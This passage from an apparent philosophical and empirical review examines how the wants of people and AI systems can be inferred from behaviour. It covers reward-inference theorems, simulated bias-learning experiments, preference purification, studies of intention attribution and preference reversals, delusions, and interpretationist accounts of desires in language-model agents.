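The comparison is misleading. H's desire for oranges seems to be a fact about H. It would become an "ought" only if we added that somebody ought to get H some. The same proof also works for things that nobody considers normative. Suppose a thermometer reads 20 degrees, but it could be any kind of device that turns temperatures into readings. Then every temperature is compatible with the reading, because the thermometer might be stuck at 20 or run backwards. We need some assumption about how the thermometer works to infer the temperature, but that assumption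 doesn't have to be normative.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that normative assumptions encode beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Beliefs of the first kind are empirical priors, or estimates of how probable something is before one looks at the evidence in hand. It may be hard to say where they come from, but "people seldom want to get soaked" is still a claim about people. Beliefs of the second kind combine a standard that sorts behaviour into more and less rational with the claim that people mostly meet it. Someone could use the standard and believe the claim without thinking that anybody ought to be rational, just as Schroeder's vicar could sort crimes by commandment after losing his faith.

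Their best argument for calling the assumptions normative is that we all make them. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. This is a good argument that we have such priors, but not that they are normative. Evolution could have given us priors that are simply true, as it may have given babies correct expectations about solid objects. What would make them true depends on whether there is any fact about the woman's wants beyond her behaviour, which the theorem doesn't address.

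### Looking inside

Naturalists think there is such a fact, and that we should look for it in what produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann try this themselves in an appendix about a poker player called Alice. She holds a strong hand, but her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. She stays in the game, so she must expect to win if she wants the money, or to lose if she wants to flatter Bob.

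Suppose Alice is a computer program that comes in two versions. One estimates its chance of winning from the cards and stays in if the chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and stays in if it is below a half. Anyone who could read the code would know which want to attribute to Alice. But the example doesn't really test the theorem, because the two versions would behave differently in some other hands. With the same cards and a nervous Bob, the first would stay in and the second would fold. The theorem already allows the observer to know about those hands.

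A better test is a pair of programs that behave identically in every possible hand. One stores a table of how good each outcome is and searches for the move with the best prospects. The other is a list of what to do in each situation. If an engineer edits the table so that losing counts as good, the first program will play differently, but the list contains no values to edit. A planner specifies what somebody would do if she had other wants, and a record of her behaviour with her actual wants doesn't include this. Engineers can find it out by intervening on the program, so they could show that the planner which ignores rewards is the wrong description of the first program, although it may be the right description of the second.

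Looking inside a program does less to settle the sign-flipped pair. A program that stores −10 for a loss and looks for the highest number will play just like one that stores 10 for a loss and looks for the lowest. Engineers use both conventions and call the number in the second a cost. Nobody would say the second program wants to lose and keeps failing. The number is a cost because the program steers away from outcomes where it is high. This is the dispositional theory of wanting, which defines wanting partly as a tendency to take the means to one's ends and so excludes the sign-flipped pair by definition. Here at least, some rationality seems to be part of what we mean by wanting, as the constitutive reading holds, and not just a guess about how people or programs happen to work.

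Internal facts can therefore settle more than the theorem suggests, but only together with a theory of what wants are. Armstrong and Mindermann add that reading Alice's code works only if the variable named after her chance of winning represents that chance. Nobody has named the variables in a brain. The engineers could also know everything about the workings of the robot that passed the carrots and took the bananas, and still disagree about what it wanted.

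### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested how well a learning system could work out biases and rewards in practice. They used simulated people, because they needed to know the true rewards in order to check the answers. Each one moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. There were six kinds:

- One planned perfectly.
- One was short-sighted and saw only nearby rewards.
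- One was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident.
- Two gave too much weight to immediate rewards. The naive one gave in to temptations along its route, while the sophisticated one foresaw them and took a detour.

Each kind also had a noisy version, which made twelve in all. The learning system saw 8,000 demonstrations from one of them and used a neural network as its model of the planner. The researchers then calculated how much true reward somebody would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards perfectly:

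| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that the person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

The system that started from nothing learned almost nothing about what the simulated people wanted, but it was the best at predicting what they would do. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, against 63.6 per cent for the system that had started from an optimal planner. Choosing a system by its predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one that was useless as an assistant. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem should lead us to expect that a system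 can predict people's actions well without learning what they want.

One of the successful systems relied on the assumption that people are close to rational, and the other was given what people wanted in most of the tasks. Both also relied on the assumption that rewards depend only on the square a person is on, not on which move she makes. This implicitly rules out the explanation that she wants to make exactly the moves she makes.

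Shah and colleagues thought their results were mixed, because the neural network was a poor planner. When an exact planning method replaced it, inference from the perfect planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, compared with about 87 per cent for the network. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their figures seem to support that only for simulated people whose behaviour had no noise. For the noisy version of the perfect planner, the exact method recovered 8.7 per cent, and its average over all twelve simulated people was 71.9 per cent, well below the two successful learners. No real people took part, so how they would compare is unknown, and they probably don't have the same bias in every task.

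### When the model of the person is wrong

Any model of human choice will be wrong somewhere. Skalse and Abate say that a complete model would answer many of the main questions in psychology and artificial intelligence. They therefore ask how wrong a model can be before it leads to false conclusions about rewards, and derive exact conditions for the models that researchers use most. They also cite experiments in which a wrong model of the chooser led to large errors about rewards, and a more accurate model led to smaller ones. Rachel Freedman and colleagues found that being wrong about which options a person was choosing from is sometimes catastrophic. For example, if H took apples because the oranges were out of sight, an assistant that thinks H saw both will wrongly conclude that H prefers apples.

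Irrationality can sometimes make a person's wants easier to infer, though. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person walks away regardless of which reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers. An observer who knows she is an optimist therefore learns more about her preference than about the rational person's.

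Researchers are still working on each part of the problem in 2026:

- *Varying β*: Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a different β for different answers, so that a judgement counts for less where a bias is likely to have affected it.
- *People who are still learning*: Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study someone who acts badly at first and improves. They prove that an observer can infer her rewards in some such settings, and that in others no method can guarantee it.
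- *Intervening*: *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers a user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what she already believes. It proves that no method that sees only her actions can identify the bias any better than guessing. A period in which her choices earn no reward makes the bias identifiable, but this doesn't work for every kind of bias, and the tests so far are simulations.

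All three results rely on something besides observed choices to infer what people want: a theory of where bias occurs, an assumption about how people improve, or an experiment. None of these is a normative claim. But deciding that a judgement is biased requires a standard, and economists disagree about whether there is always a correct one.

### The rational agent inside the person

In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and then said what prices they would sell it back for. Both groups had the same two options, leaving with a mug or with money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. It would be hard to argue that this difference is reasonable, but that doesn't show which price is the mistake.

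Many economists treat such inconsistencies as errors and try to reconstruct the preferences behind them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, appeal to what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this approach "preference purification". Han Bleichrodt and colleagues apply it to the case of a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. They fit a psychological model to the answers and remove the parts that represent biases. They then use the rest of the model, which satisfies the axioms of expected utility. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they separate the patient's planner from the reward function and replace the planner with a rational one.

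Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists use the psychology of the shell to explain mistakes, but they don't explain how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences should be consistent. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, such as choosing the more expensive of two companies that sell exactly the same electricity, but there is no similar fact about what a mug is worth to someone.

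Their main example is Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake and fruit is nearer the front. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but also Einstein's intelligence, perfect self-control and all the information there is. He knows precisely what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he still may not be able to work out which is better, all things considered. If he can't, he might as well follow his inclination and take the one nearer the front, and it is hard to see what error of reasoning he would be making. If a rational person must have a settled preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, perhaps arbitrarily, and there would be no reason to say that Joe had it all along.

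They make a similar point about a puzzle due to the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $500,000, a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. If U is utility and getting nothing counts as 0, these preferences imply

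0.11 × U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000) and 0.10 × U($2,500,000) > 0.11 × U($500,000),

which can't both be true. Bleichrodt's method would treat the people as misjudging the probabilities, and correct for it. But the experimenter has just told them the probabilities, and if asked, they would surely repeat them correctly. They have behaved *as if* they held false beliefs, which isn't evidence that they do.

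This criticism is convincing if purification is supposed to uncover how somebody would reason. *The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that purification doesn't have to do that. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns how their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences are a coherent version of the preferences a person has, and we don't have to imagine an inner agent who holds them. But this account doesn't determine what the mug is worth, because a student could become consistent by settling on $3.12, $7.12 or something in between.

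Infante and colleagues would allow the doctor to use Bleichrodt's method for a more modest purpose, which they call regularisation. She has to choose some treatment, and a consistent model of the patient's preferences may help her choose well, but she shouldn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. An AI assistant will often be in her position. If H takes oranges when they are at the front of the shop and apples when they aren't, the assistant can adopt a model on which H prefers oranges, and H may be happy with the results. But H's own wants left open which fruit H prefers, and the assistant would have settled that by adopting the model. It would therefore be doing what H wants only in the sense that H doesn't mind.

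## Experiments on attributing mental states and on irrational choice

To work out what a person wants, an AI assistant has to make assumptions about how people choose. People work out one another's wants every day, so they must make such assumptions too, and psychologists have tried to identify them.

Experiments can show whether people use norms of rationality when they attribute attitudes, and whether they still attribute attitudes to someone who breaks those norms. Neither result would settle what attitudes are. Most people recognise gold by its colour, but studying how they recognise it would not reveal that gold is the element with 79 protons. Similarly, people might always assume rationality only because the assumption works, as the evidential reading holds. The results still matter because interpretationists often defend the constitutive reading by appealing to what we would find unintelligible.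 If people easily understand someone whom the theory counts as unintelligible, that is evidence against the theory.

### Infants and the direct route

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed infants a cartoon in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier and showed them two new films. In one, the small circle made the same jump. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise, although they had seen that movement many times and never seen the straight path. Other infants, who had first watched the circle jump while the barrier stood out of its way, didn't look reliably longer at either film.

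The infants in the first group apparently expected the circle to take the most efficient route to its goal. Gergely and Csibra later argued that this expectation doesn't require any idea of beliefs or wants. An infant needs only to represent an action, a goal and the physical obstacles, and to assume that the action is an efficient way to reach the goal given those obstacles. If they are right, people apply something like the norm of taking the means to one's ends before they attribute attitudes at all. Slightly younger infants can already use this assumption to compare goals. In 2017, Shari Liu and colleagues reported that ten-month-olds who had seen a character jump a higher barrier for one target than for another expected the character to choose the first target.

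These studies provide little evidence about whether the norm is part of having wants, because a cartoon circle wants nothing, yet for a few seconds it moves as the norm requires. The infants who saw the pointless jumps are more interesting, because they saw the norm broken and seem to have formed no expectation. Looking times can't show whether they attributed no goal to the circle or attributed one without knowing how the circle would pursue it.

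### Working backwards from a path

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned the same idea into a numerical model in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). They showed adults a film of a figure moving around a simple enclosure with three marked goals, stopped it partway, and asked how likely each goal was. In their model, they assumed that the figure was noisily rational and used Bayes' theorem to infer its goal from its path.

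Suppose H reaches a fork between two aisles in a shop. The right-hand aisle is a short route to the oranges and a long route to the apples. Someone who wants oranges turns right 90 per cent of the time, and someone who wants apples does so 20 per cent of the time. If an onlooker starts out thinking both goals equally likely and then sees H turn right, the onlooker's probability that H wants oranges should be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 per cent.

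The most successful version of the model, which allowed the figure to change its goal along the way, had a correlation of about 0.97 with people's average ratings. A version with fixed goals did clearly worse, because people tended to interpret the figure charitably when it turned back, concluding that it had changed its mind rather than that it was bad at getting where it wanted to go.

This kind of inference requires only that behaviour depend on the goal in a way the onlooker knows. If the onlooker knew that a figure reliably walked away from its goal, its movement would be as informative as that of a figure that walked towards it. People evidently assume that behaviour is efficient unless they have reason not to.

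### The chairman who didn't care

Other norms seem to affect attributions too. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman whose vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. Uttich and Lombrozo recount in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions* (2010) that 82 per cent of participants said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme helped the environment and the chairman cared just as little, only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally.

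Other researchers have found the same asymmetry in different cultures and in preschool children. Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world retested 28 published findings, reproduced it in 2018 with thousands of participants.

Participants judged what the chairman did intentionally, which may differ from what he was trying to do. He said he was trying to make money. So the finding doesn't directly concern Christiano's definition, but if moral judgement influences how people use "intentionally", it may also influence how they use "trying" and "wanting".

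Knobe concluded that moral considerations are part of our basic competence with the concept of intentional action. If so, the concept involves moral norms as well as any norms of rationality. Others think people's grasp of the concept is purely factual, but something such as anger at the chairman or a wish to blame him distorts their answers.

Uttich and Lombrozo offer a third explanation. Norms give people reasons to comply, so a person who complies reveals little about herself, while a person who doesn't must have had a stronger reason not to. When a graduation speaker wears a black gown, we don't infer that she loves such gowns, because custom gives her a reason to wear one. If she wears it to a café, we look for an explanation in her own mind. Similarly, the chairman who harms the environment reveals that he values it less than profit, while the chairman who helps it doesn't reveal how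 he would choose between the two.

They tested this in three experiments with students:

- *Same harm, different standard*: The programme always had a 25 per cent chance of harming the environment, and always did. For some of the 300 students, the industry's standard permitted a risk of up to 45 per cent, and for others only 5 per cent. Other stories replaced the moral norm with a custom, such as making gadgets in a dark colour. On a scale from 1 to 7, students gave higher ratings for "intentionally" when the agent broke the norm, whether it was moral or not.
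- *Heroes and villains*: A henchman's plan to rob a bank would also make the townspeople either more or less ill, and he didn't care which. In a matching story, the agent worked for a superhero. The 96 students took the part of an assistant to the hero or the villain. They rated harm as more intentional than help when the agent worked for the hero, but not when he worked for the villain, where the rating for help was slightly higher. They still considered the harm bad when they answered from their own point of view.
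- *Predictions*: Another 156 students predicted what Knobe's chairman, and a doctor in a similar story, would do next. Their predictions moved further from those of students who knew nothing about the two men when the side effect had been harmful. The difference was clear for the chairman and weaker for the doctor.

The first experiment shows that a norm can change the judgement while the outcome stays the same, but the change is small. In the story about the chairman, it was not statistically significant at first. With 431 further participants, the average rating was 4.96 when he exceeded the permitted risk and 4.42 when he didn't. When Uttich and Lombrozo used Knobe's own contrast, the averages were 5.3 for harm and 1.4 for help. They reply that people also apply their own norm against harming the environment to both versions of the permitted-risk story. That is plausible, but if so, this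 experiment can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from an inference about the chairman and how much from disapproval of him. The henchman story is better evidence that disapproval isn't the whole explanation, although only eight people read each version.

Edouard Machery's rival explanation is that people regard costs as intentional. In his story, a man who orders the largest smoothie has to pay an extra dollar, and most people say he paid it intentionally. If he gets a free cup instead, most say he didn't get it intentionally. Ron Mallon answered with a story about a terrorist who sets out to harm Americans and also harms Australians, which he welcomes. People said he harmed the Australians intentionally too, although this was no cost to him. Uttich and Lombrozo think readers of Mallon's story probably still applied the general norm against harming people.

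If they are right, people use moral norms as evidence of what someone wants, and can do so without accepting the norms. The students judged the henchman by the standards of villains without sharing them. But the inference still relies on rationality, because it assumes that anyone who breaks a norm has a strong enough reason to. It would reveal nothing about a person who broke norms for no reason.

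People also use this vocabulary for machines, though less readily. In 2019, Serena Marchesi and colleagues showed people photographs of a humanoid robot and had them move a slider between a mechanical explanation of its behaviour and a mental one. The average was about 41 on a scale where 100 meant fully mental. Researchers could easily replace Knobe's chairman with an AI system, but the answers would show how people use the word "intentionally", not whether the system had intentions.

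### The priest and the deacon

If people use so many norms, it is hard to see why interpretationists should single out one. Davidson chose intelligibility and Dennett chose prediction, while the philosopher Bruno Mölder prefers whatever interpretation competent members of a person's community would give. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that each account describes only some of what people do when they interpret one another. We also attribute beliefs to judge others, regulate their behaviour, and look good to our friends.

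Curry's example is a Catholic parishioner who goes to Mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but tells her Bible study group that she isn't so sure about Easter. Her deacon says she doesn't believe in the resurrection. Her priest says she does, because he regards thoughtful participation in the life of the Church as the surest sign of belief. The deacon and the priest agree about everything she does, thinks and feels, but differ over which pattern of behaviour and feeling counts as believing in the resurrection.

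Curry also cites psychological evidence that such patterns vary. People have more detailed models of the beliefs of those in their own group, and members of collectivist cultures are less likely to attribute abnormal beliefs to their compatriots. He concludes that interpretationists face a dilemma. They can deny that any norm of interpretation is part of what belief is, and say that a person believes something relative to an interpreter's model of that belief. Or they can keep such norms but accept that different ones apply when interpreters have different purposes. Either way, there may be no single answer to what the parishioner believes. Curry prefers the first option and compares belief to colour, since a raspberry may be dull red to a person and vivid to a bear without either being wrong.

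The variety of purposes for which people attribute beliefs doesn't establish this by itself. Someone who attributes a belief to a stranger to put him in his place may be wrong about what the stranger believes. The priest and the deacon can both be right only because Curry stipulates that neither is mistaken about how the parishioner is disposed to behave. People who disagree about what someone believes usually disagree about how that person is disposed to behave too. Curry also stipulates that the priest and the deacon agree about the parishioner's intentions, so his example gives us no reason to think that what a person is *trying* to do depends on who is interpreting her.

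Curry does not allow interpreters to use just any model. If the priest counted everyone who supported the right football team as believing in the resurrection, he wouldn't be talking about belief. Curry says the models that serve people best pick out dispositions to act in ways that would achieve the believer's goals if the world were as she takes it to be. This is close to the norm of taking the means to one's ends. He regards it as a product of evolution and social pressure, not as part of what belief is, but the priest's and deacon's models would share this norm.

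### Davidson in the laboratory

Davidson's views about rationality grew partly out of his own experiments. He moved to Stanford in 1951, where he began working on decision theory with the philosopher Patrick Suppes. In spring 1954, the two of them and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried to measure how much money was worth to people from their choices between small gambles, without assuming that people believed the official odds. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, explains that psychologists had found people distorting even simple probabilities. Davidson and his colleagues therefore used a die with the nonsense syllable ZEJ on three faces and ZOJ on the other three, so that nobody would favour either outcome.

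They adapted a method of Frank Ramsey's for measuring beliefs and desires together. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson’s Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, sets it out. Suppose that a woman can have $11 if ZEJ comes up and nothing if ZOJ does, or the other way round, and that she doesn't mind which. If she maximises expected utility, then

p(ZEJ) u($11) + p(ZOJ) u($0) = p(ZEJ) u($0) + p(ZOJ) u($11),

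and therefore

[p(ZEJ) − p(ZOJ)] × [u($11) − u($0)] = 0.

She would rather have $11 than nothing, so she must consider the two syllables equally likely. The experimenters can now measure her utilities. If she is also indifferent between the gamble "$11 or nothing" and the gamble "$4 or $6", then

u($11) + u($0) = u($4) + u($6), so u($11) − u($6) = u($4) − u($0).

Going from $6 to $11 is worth as much to her as going from nothing to $4. With enough of these comparisons, the experimenters can infer from her other bets how probable she considers other events.

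Every step assumes that she maximises expected utility and that her utilities don't change between questions. In the 1950s Davidson and Suppes treated these assumptions as testable. They wrote that if the predictions failed, one would have to reject the combination of the theory and its application to the experiment. The 1954 results seemed to them to support the theory.

People don't always choose the same way twice, as Davidson and Marschak (1958) noted at the start of *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*. In another experiment, Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith had people make the same kinds of choices over six sessions. Some of their preferences were circular at first, but by the end everyone was almost perfectly consistent, despite receiving no reward or feedback. When Davidson treated the option a person chose most often as the one she really preferred, he found almost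 no inconsistencies, even in the early sessions. He couldn't construct a theory that explained this, and gave up experimental psychology.

He later took the experiment to show how easily we can find a consistent pattern in people's choices, and how inclined we are to write off the exceptions as slips. He went on to argue that attributing a preference to someone makes sense only against a background of coherent attitudes. According to Lepore and Ludwig's *Davidson*, he also learned from decision theory that a few formal conditions on simple concepts can define a powerful structure, but that the structure doesn't describe the world until we apply it to data. His theory of interpretation has the same form, with truth as the simple concept and charity governing how we apply it.

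Lee thinks he drew the wrong lesson. On her account, he had been using rationality the way physicists use frictionless planes, as a simplification to be corrected when the evidence requires it, and he should have continued to do so. This is the evidential reading, and it explains the experiment just as well. The experiment doesn't even show that the participants had consistent preferences from the start. They may have formed their preferences as they went along, in which case the early inconsistencies weren't slips.

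Suppes also disagreed with Davidson, his former colleague, who had argued that when a man takes an apple instead of a pear, we can't tell what he has chosen without interpreting his speech. He may want the red one, or the one on the left. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985) answers that this is an ordinary problem of experimental design, which physicists also face when they want to know what is moving a particle. An experimenter can swap the fruits around. Suppes adds that psychologists have learned a great deal about the preferences of animals, which can't speak, and that a dog waiting at the door believes that its mistress is coming. He is surely right that we can often discover a preference without words. But the experimenter who swaps the fruits still expects the man to want something that makes sense of his choices, such as apples, rather than something that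 changes arbitrarily with the time of day.

### Circular choices and reversed preferences

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky designed an experiment to produce circular preferences. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Some people chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, which had almost the same chance of winning. When they compared the first and last gambles, the difference in chances was obvious, and they chose the better chance. Davidson's tenant reasoned about her houses in much the same way. Observers easily understand such people, attributing to them a desire for money, roughly correct beliefs about the odds, and a habit of ignoring small differences.

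Whether their preferences really are circular is another matter. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsider Tversky's data and argue that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences is lacking. One reason is that people's preferences may vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose that H wakes up each morning with one of three rankings, all equally common:

| H's ranking that morning | Apples or pears? | Pears or plums? | Plums or apples? |
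|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, pears, plums | Apples | Pears | Apples |
| Pears, plums, apples | Pears | Pears | Plums |
| Plums, apples, pears | Apples | Plums | Plums |

H has a transitive ranking of apples, pears and plums every morning, but the ranking changes from day to day. Over a year, H chooses apples over pears, pears over plums, and plums over apples two-thirds of the time each. Davidson's rule of going by the most frequent choice would lead us to attribute a circular preference to H, who has never had one. Each transitive ranking can agree with at most two of these three choices, so the three shares can't add up to more than 2. If each share were 80 per cent, the total would be 2.4, and changes in a transitive ranking couldn't explain H's choices.

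Even then, an interpreter who wanted to save transitivity could say that H's preferences change whenever somebody offers a different pair of fruits. No sequence of choices can rule this out. Davidson and Suppes had noticed that testing for consistency is difficult unless preferences stay the same during the test. So transitivity is a poor candidate for a discovery about everyone with preferences, because nothing would count as discovering that someone's preferences were intransitive.

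A different kind of inconsistency arises between what people choose and what they say an option is worth. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied pairs of bets like these:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | Lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | Lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people would rather play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In a 1971 experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman reported that only about a tenth of such reversals involved circular preferences. Most reversals occurred because people overpriced the long shot, probably because they were thinking about money and the large prize caught their attention.

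This explanation attributes ordinary attitudes to the participants. They want money, understand the odds and mean to name a fair price, but they name the wrong one. Psychologists have grounds for saying the price is wrong because it changes with the way they ask for it. Interpretationists can point out that the explanation would fail if the participants didn't want money or ignored the odds. That is true, but the experiments also show that the rationality interpretationists presuppose can't include always valuing the same thing equally, however someone asks about it.

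Davidson and Suppes might have missed some of these findings because they counted someone as indifferent between two gambles if she chose each over the other at different times. As Lee points out, a person who changes her choice when an experimenter describes the same gambles differently would count as indifferent. Kahneman and Tversky instead assumed that people believed the odds they were told. This let them see a change of choice as a reversal, and so discover that a new description can change what people choose.

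### Delusions

Participants in these experiments are reasonable most of the time. A man with Capgras delusion is a harder case. He may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife, although the woman looks and talks exactly like her, and no evidence will change his mind. Psychiatrists ordinarily say that he *believes* this, but they seem to be wrong if a belief must respond to evidence and fit with the person's other beliefs.

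Some philosophers accept that conclusion and suggest that he has mistaken something he imagines for a belief, or that his words don't express any attitude. Their best evidence is that many patients don't act as if they believe what they say. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler described patients who considered themselves emperors or popes but did menial work in the hospital. A man who thinks his wife is missing may never look for her.

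Lisa Bortolotti argues against them in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009). She holds that delusions are typically beliefs, and that they are irrational in the same ways as many ordinary beliefs, though often to a greater degree. People without any illness hold superstitions and prejudices against the evidence, and contradict themselves about them. They also fail to act on beliefs they sincerely hold, as when people who believe smoking is harmful keep smoking. Some patients do act on their delusions. In 1984, David Ames reported the case of a man who tried to shoot off what he thought was a second head on his shoulders. Unless we attribute that belief to him, we can't explain what he was trying to do. Bortolotti concludes that to attribute beliefs to people, we must find them intelligible but needn't find them rational.

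Davidson would reply that the man's action makes sense because so much else about him does. He believed that guns injure heads, wanted to be rid of this head, and used a suitable means. Similarly, the husband with Capgras delusion must know what a wife is, and that a woman who only looks like his wife is somebody else. This is a fair defense of minimal rationality, but it doesn't support the claim that a believer must be *largely* rational about the subject of the belief, since the husband's delusion may distort most of his beliefs about the person he lives with.

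The hospital patient who claims to be an emperor is a less clear case. He says that he rules the country, but he sweeps the floor when a nurse tells him to. We can readily attribute to him an intention to sweep the floor, because everything he does with the broom fits it. The belief that he is an emperor fits what he says but little of what he does, and philosophers disagree about whether he has it. When a patient's speech is so incoherent that psychiatrists call it word salad, it may be impossible to say what he believes about anything. Davidson would conclude that such a patient may have no beliefs. On the evidential reading, he may still have beliefs, but his doctors have lost their usual way of finding out what they are.

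## Tests and case reports of wants and motives in AI systems

The patient who called himself an emperor also swept floors, so his doctors could compare what he said with what he did. A language model in an ordinary conversation produces only words. It will say that it is happy to help, and if a user asks it to be a pirate, it will say that it wants treasure. Researchers have therefore looked for better evidence of what such systems want by giving them tasks and asking them thousands of questions about their preferences.

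### The Valentine's party

Interpretationists can apply their theory to a machine without knowing much about how it works. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes their test roughly as follows: a system has attitudes if and only if assuming that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. People pass this test, unlike apples. The paper argues that language models pass it when they make up a name for something and use that name to refer to it, because this is easier to explain by attributing beliefs and intentions to the model than by describing how its network works.

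The case is clearer for language agents, which can also remember and act. *AI Wellbeing* discusses the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each inhabitant goes through the same steps:

1. It observes what is happening nearby and records this in English in its memory.
2. It has the language model rate how important each memory is and pick out the relevant ones.
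3. It asks the model for general conclusions about its values and relationships.
4. It makes a plan for the day, and revises the plan if something unexpected happens.

One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers. *AI Wellbeing* points out that it would be hard to say what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party. It concludes that interpretationism and the theory that wants are dispositions to act both imply that the agent wanted to hold the party.

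This example is unusually easy because the researchers had written the goal themselves. Someone who saw only the first few conversations might have thought that the agent was lonely. Wanting to hold a party becomes the better explanation once the agent uses the residents' suggestions, since doing so helps with a party but not with loneliness. The interpreter relies on the norm of taking the means to one's ends, as the neighbour did with the umbrella. A stricter test would be to tell the agent that the venue is closed that evening. We would have more reason to attribute the goal to it if it moved the party, and less if it kept inviting people there.

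*AI Wellbeing* relies on the claim that a thing has beliefs if and only if it is suitably interpretable as having them. It doesn't need the stronger claim that being interpretable is what makes the thing a believer, a distinction it takes from the philosopher William Child. Someone who regarded rationality only as a reliable sign of belief could perhaps accept the weaker claim. The paper also mentions thermometers, which Dennett would exclude for the same reason he excludes his lectern.

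Sceptics reply that fluent language makes us bad judges of this. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call the problem "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. People attributed understanding and empathy to the early chatbot ELIZA on the basis of superficial cues alone. Freire and colleagues add that a modern model's ability to keep up a convincing conversation for longer may only strengthen the illusion. This is a good reason to distrust our impressions, but interpretationists test the attribution of a want by whether it predicts what the system will do, which we can check. Freire and colleagues accept that some psychological attributions to machines may be correct.

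*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that the everyday practice of attributing mental states to language models gives us some reason to think they have beliefs and desires, though not consciousness, and that further evidence could defeat this reason. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the evidence that matters is whether the models have robust dispositions to act. For example, an agent that plans a party but drops the plan when someone rephrases its instructions probably doesn't want to hold one.

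### Which thing has the wants

Before testing what "it" wants, a researcher has to decide what "it" is. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers has considered:

- the model itself, such as GPT-4o
- the hardware that is running it
- a "virtual instance", meaning a running copy that may be spread over several machines
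- a "thread", meaning the series of processing steps behind one conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, which he says have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system quasi-desires something if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire. Chalmers uses the prefix to leave open whether the desire is real, but Congdon objects that we will eventually have to decide whether it is.

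Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote *AI Wellbeing*, sees no need to call an AI system's desires "as if" desires. In a comment on a post by the blogger pauldfr, he describes a view he and Harvey Lederman call objective interpretationism, which he explains by comparing psychology with geology. The claim that there are tectonic plates is true because our best geological theory includes them. By the same test, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the best account of its behaviour includes them. Goldstein argues that since we don't call tectonic plates "as if" objects, we shouldn't call these desires "as if" desires either. He also thinks that each conversation is roughly its own agent, and that it is misguided to look for one set of desires for the whole model.

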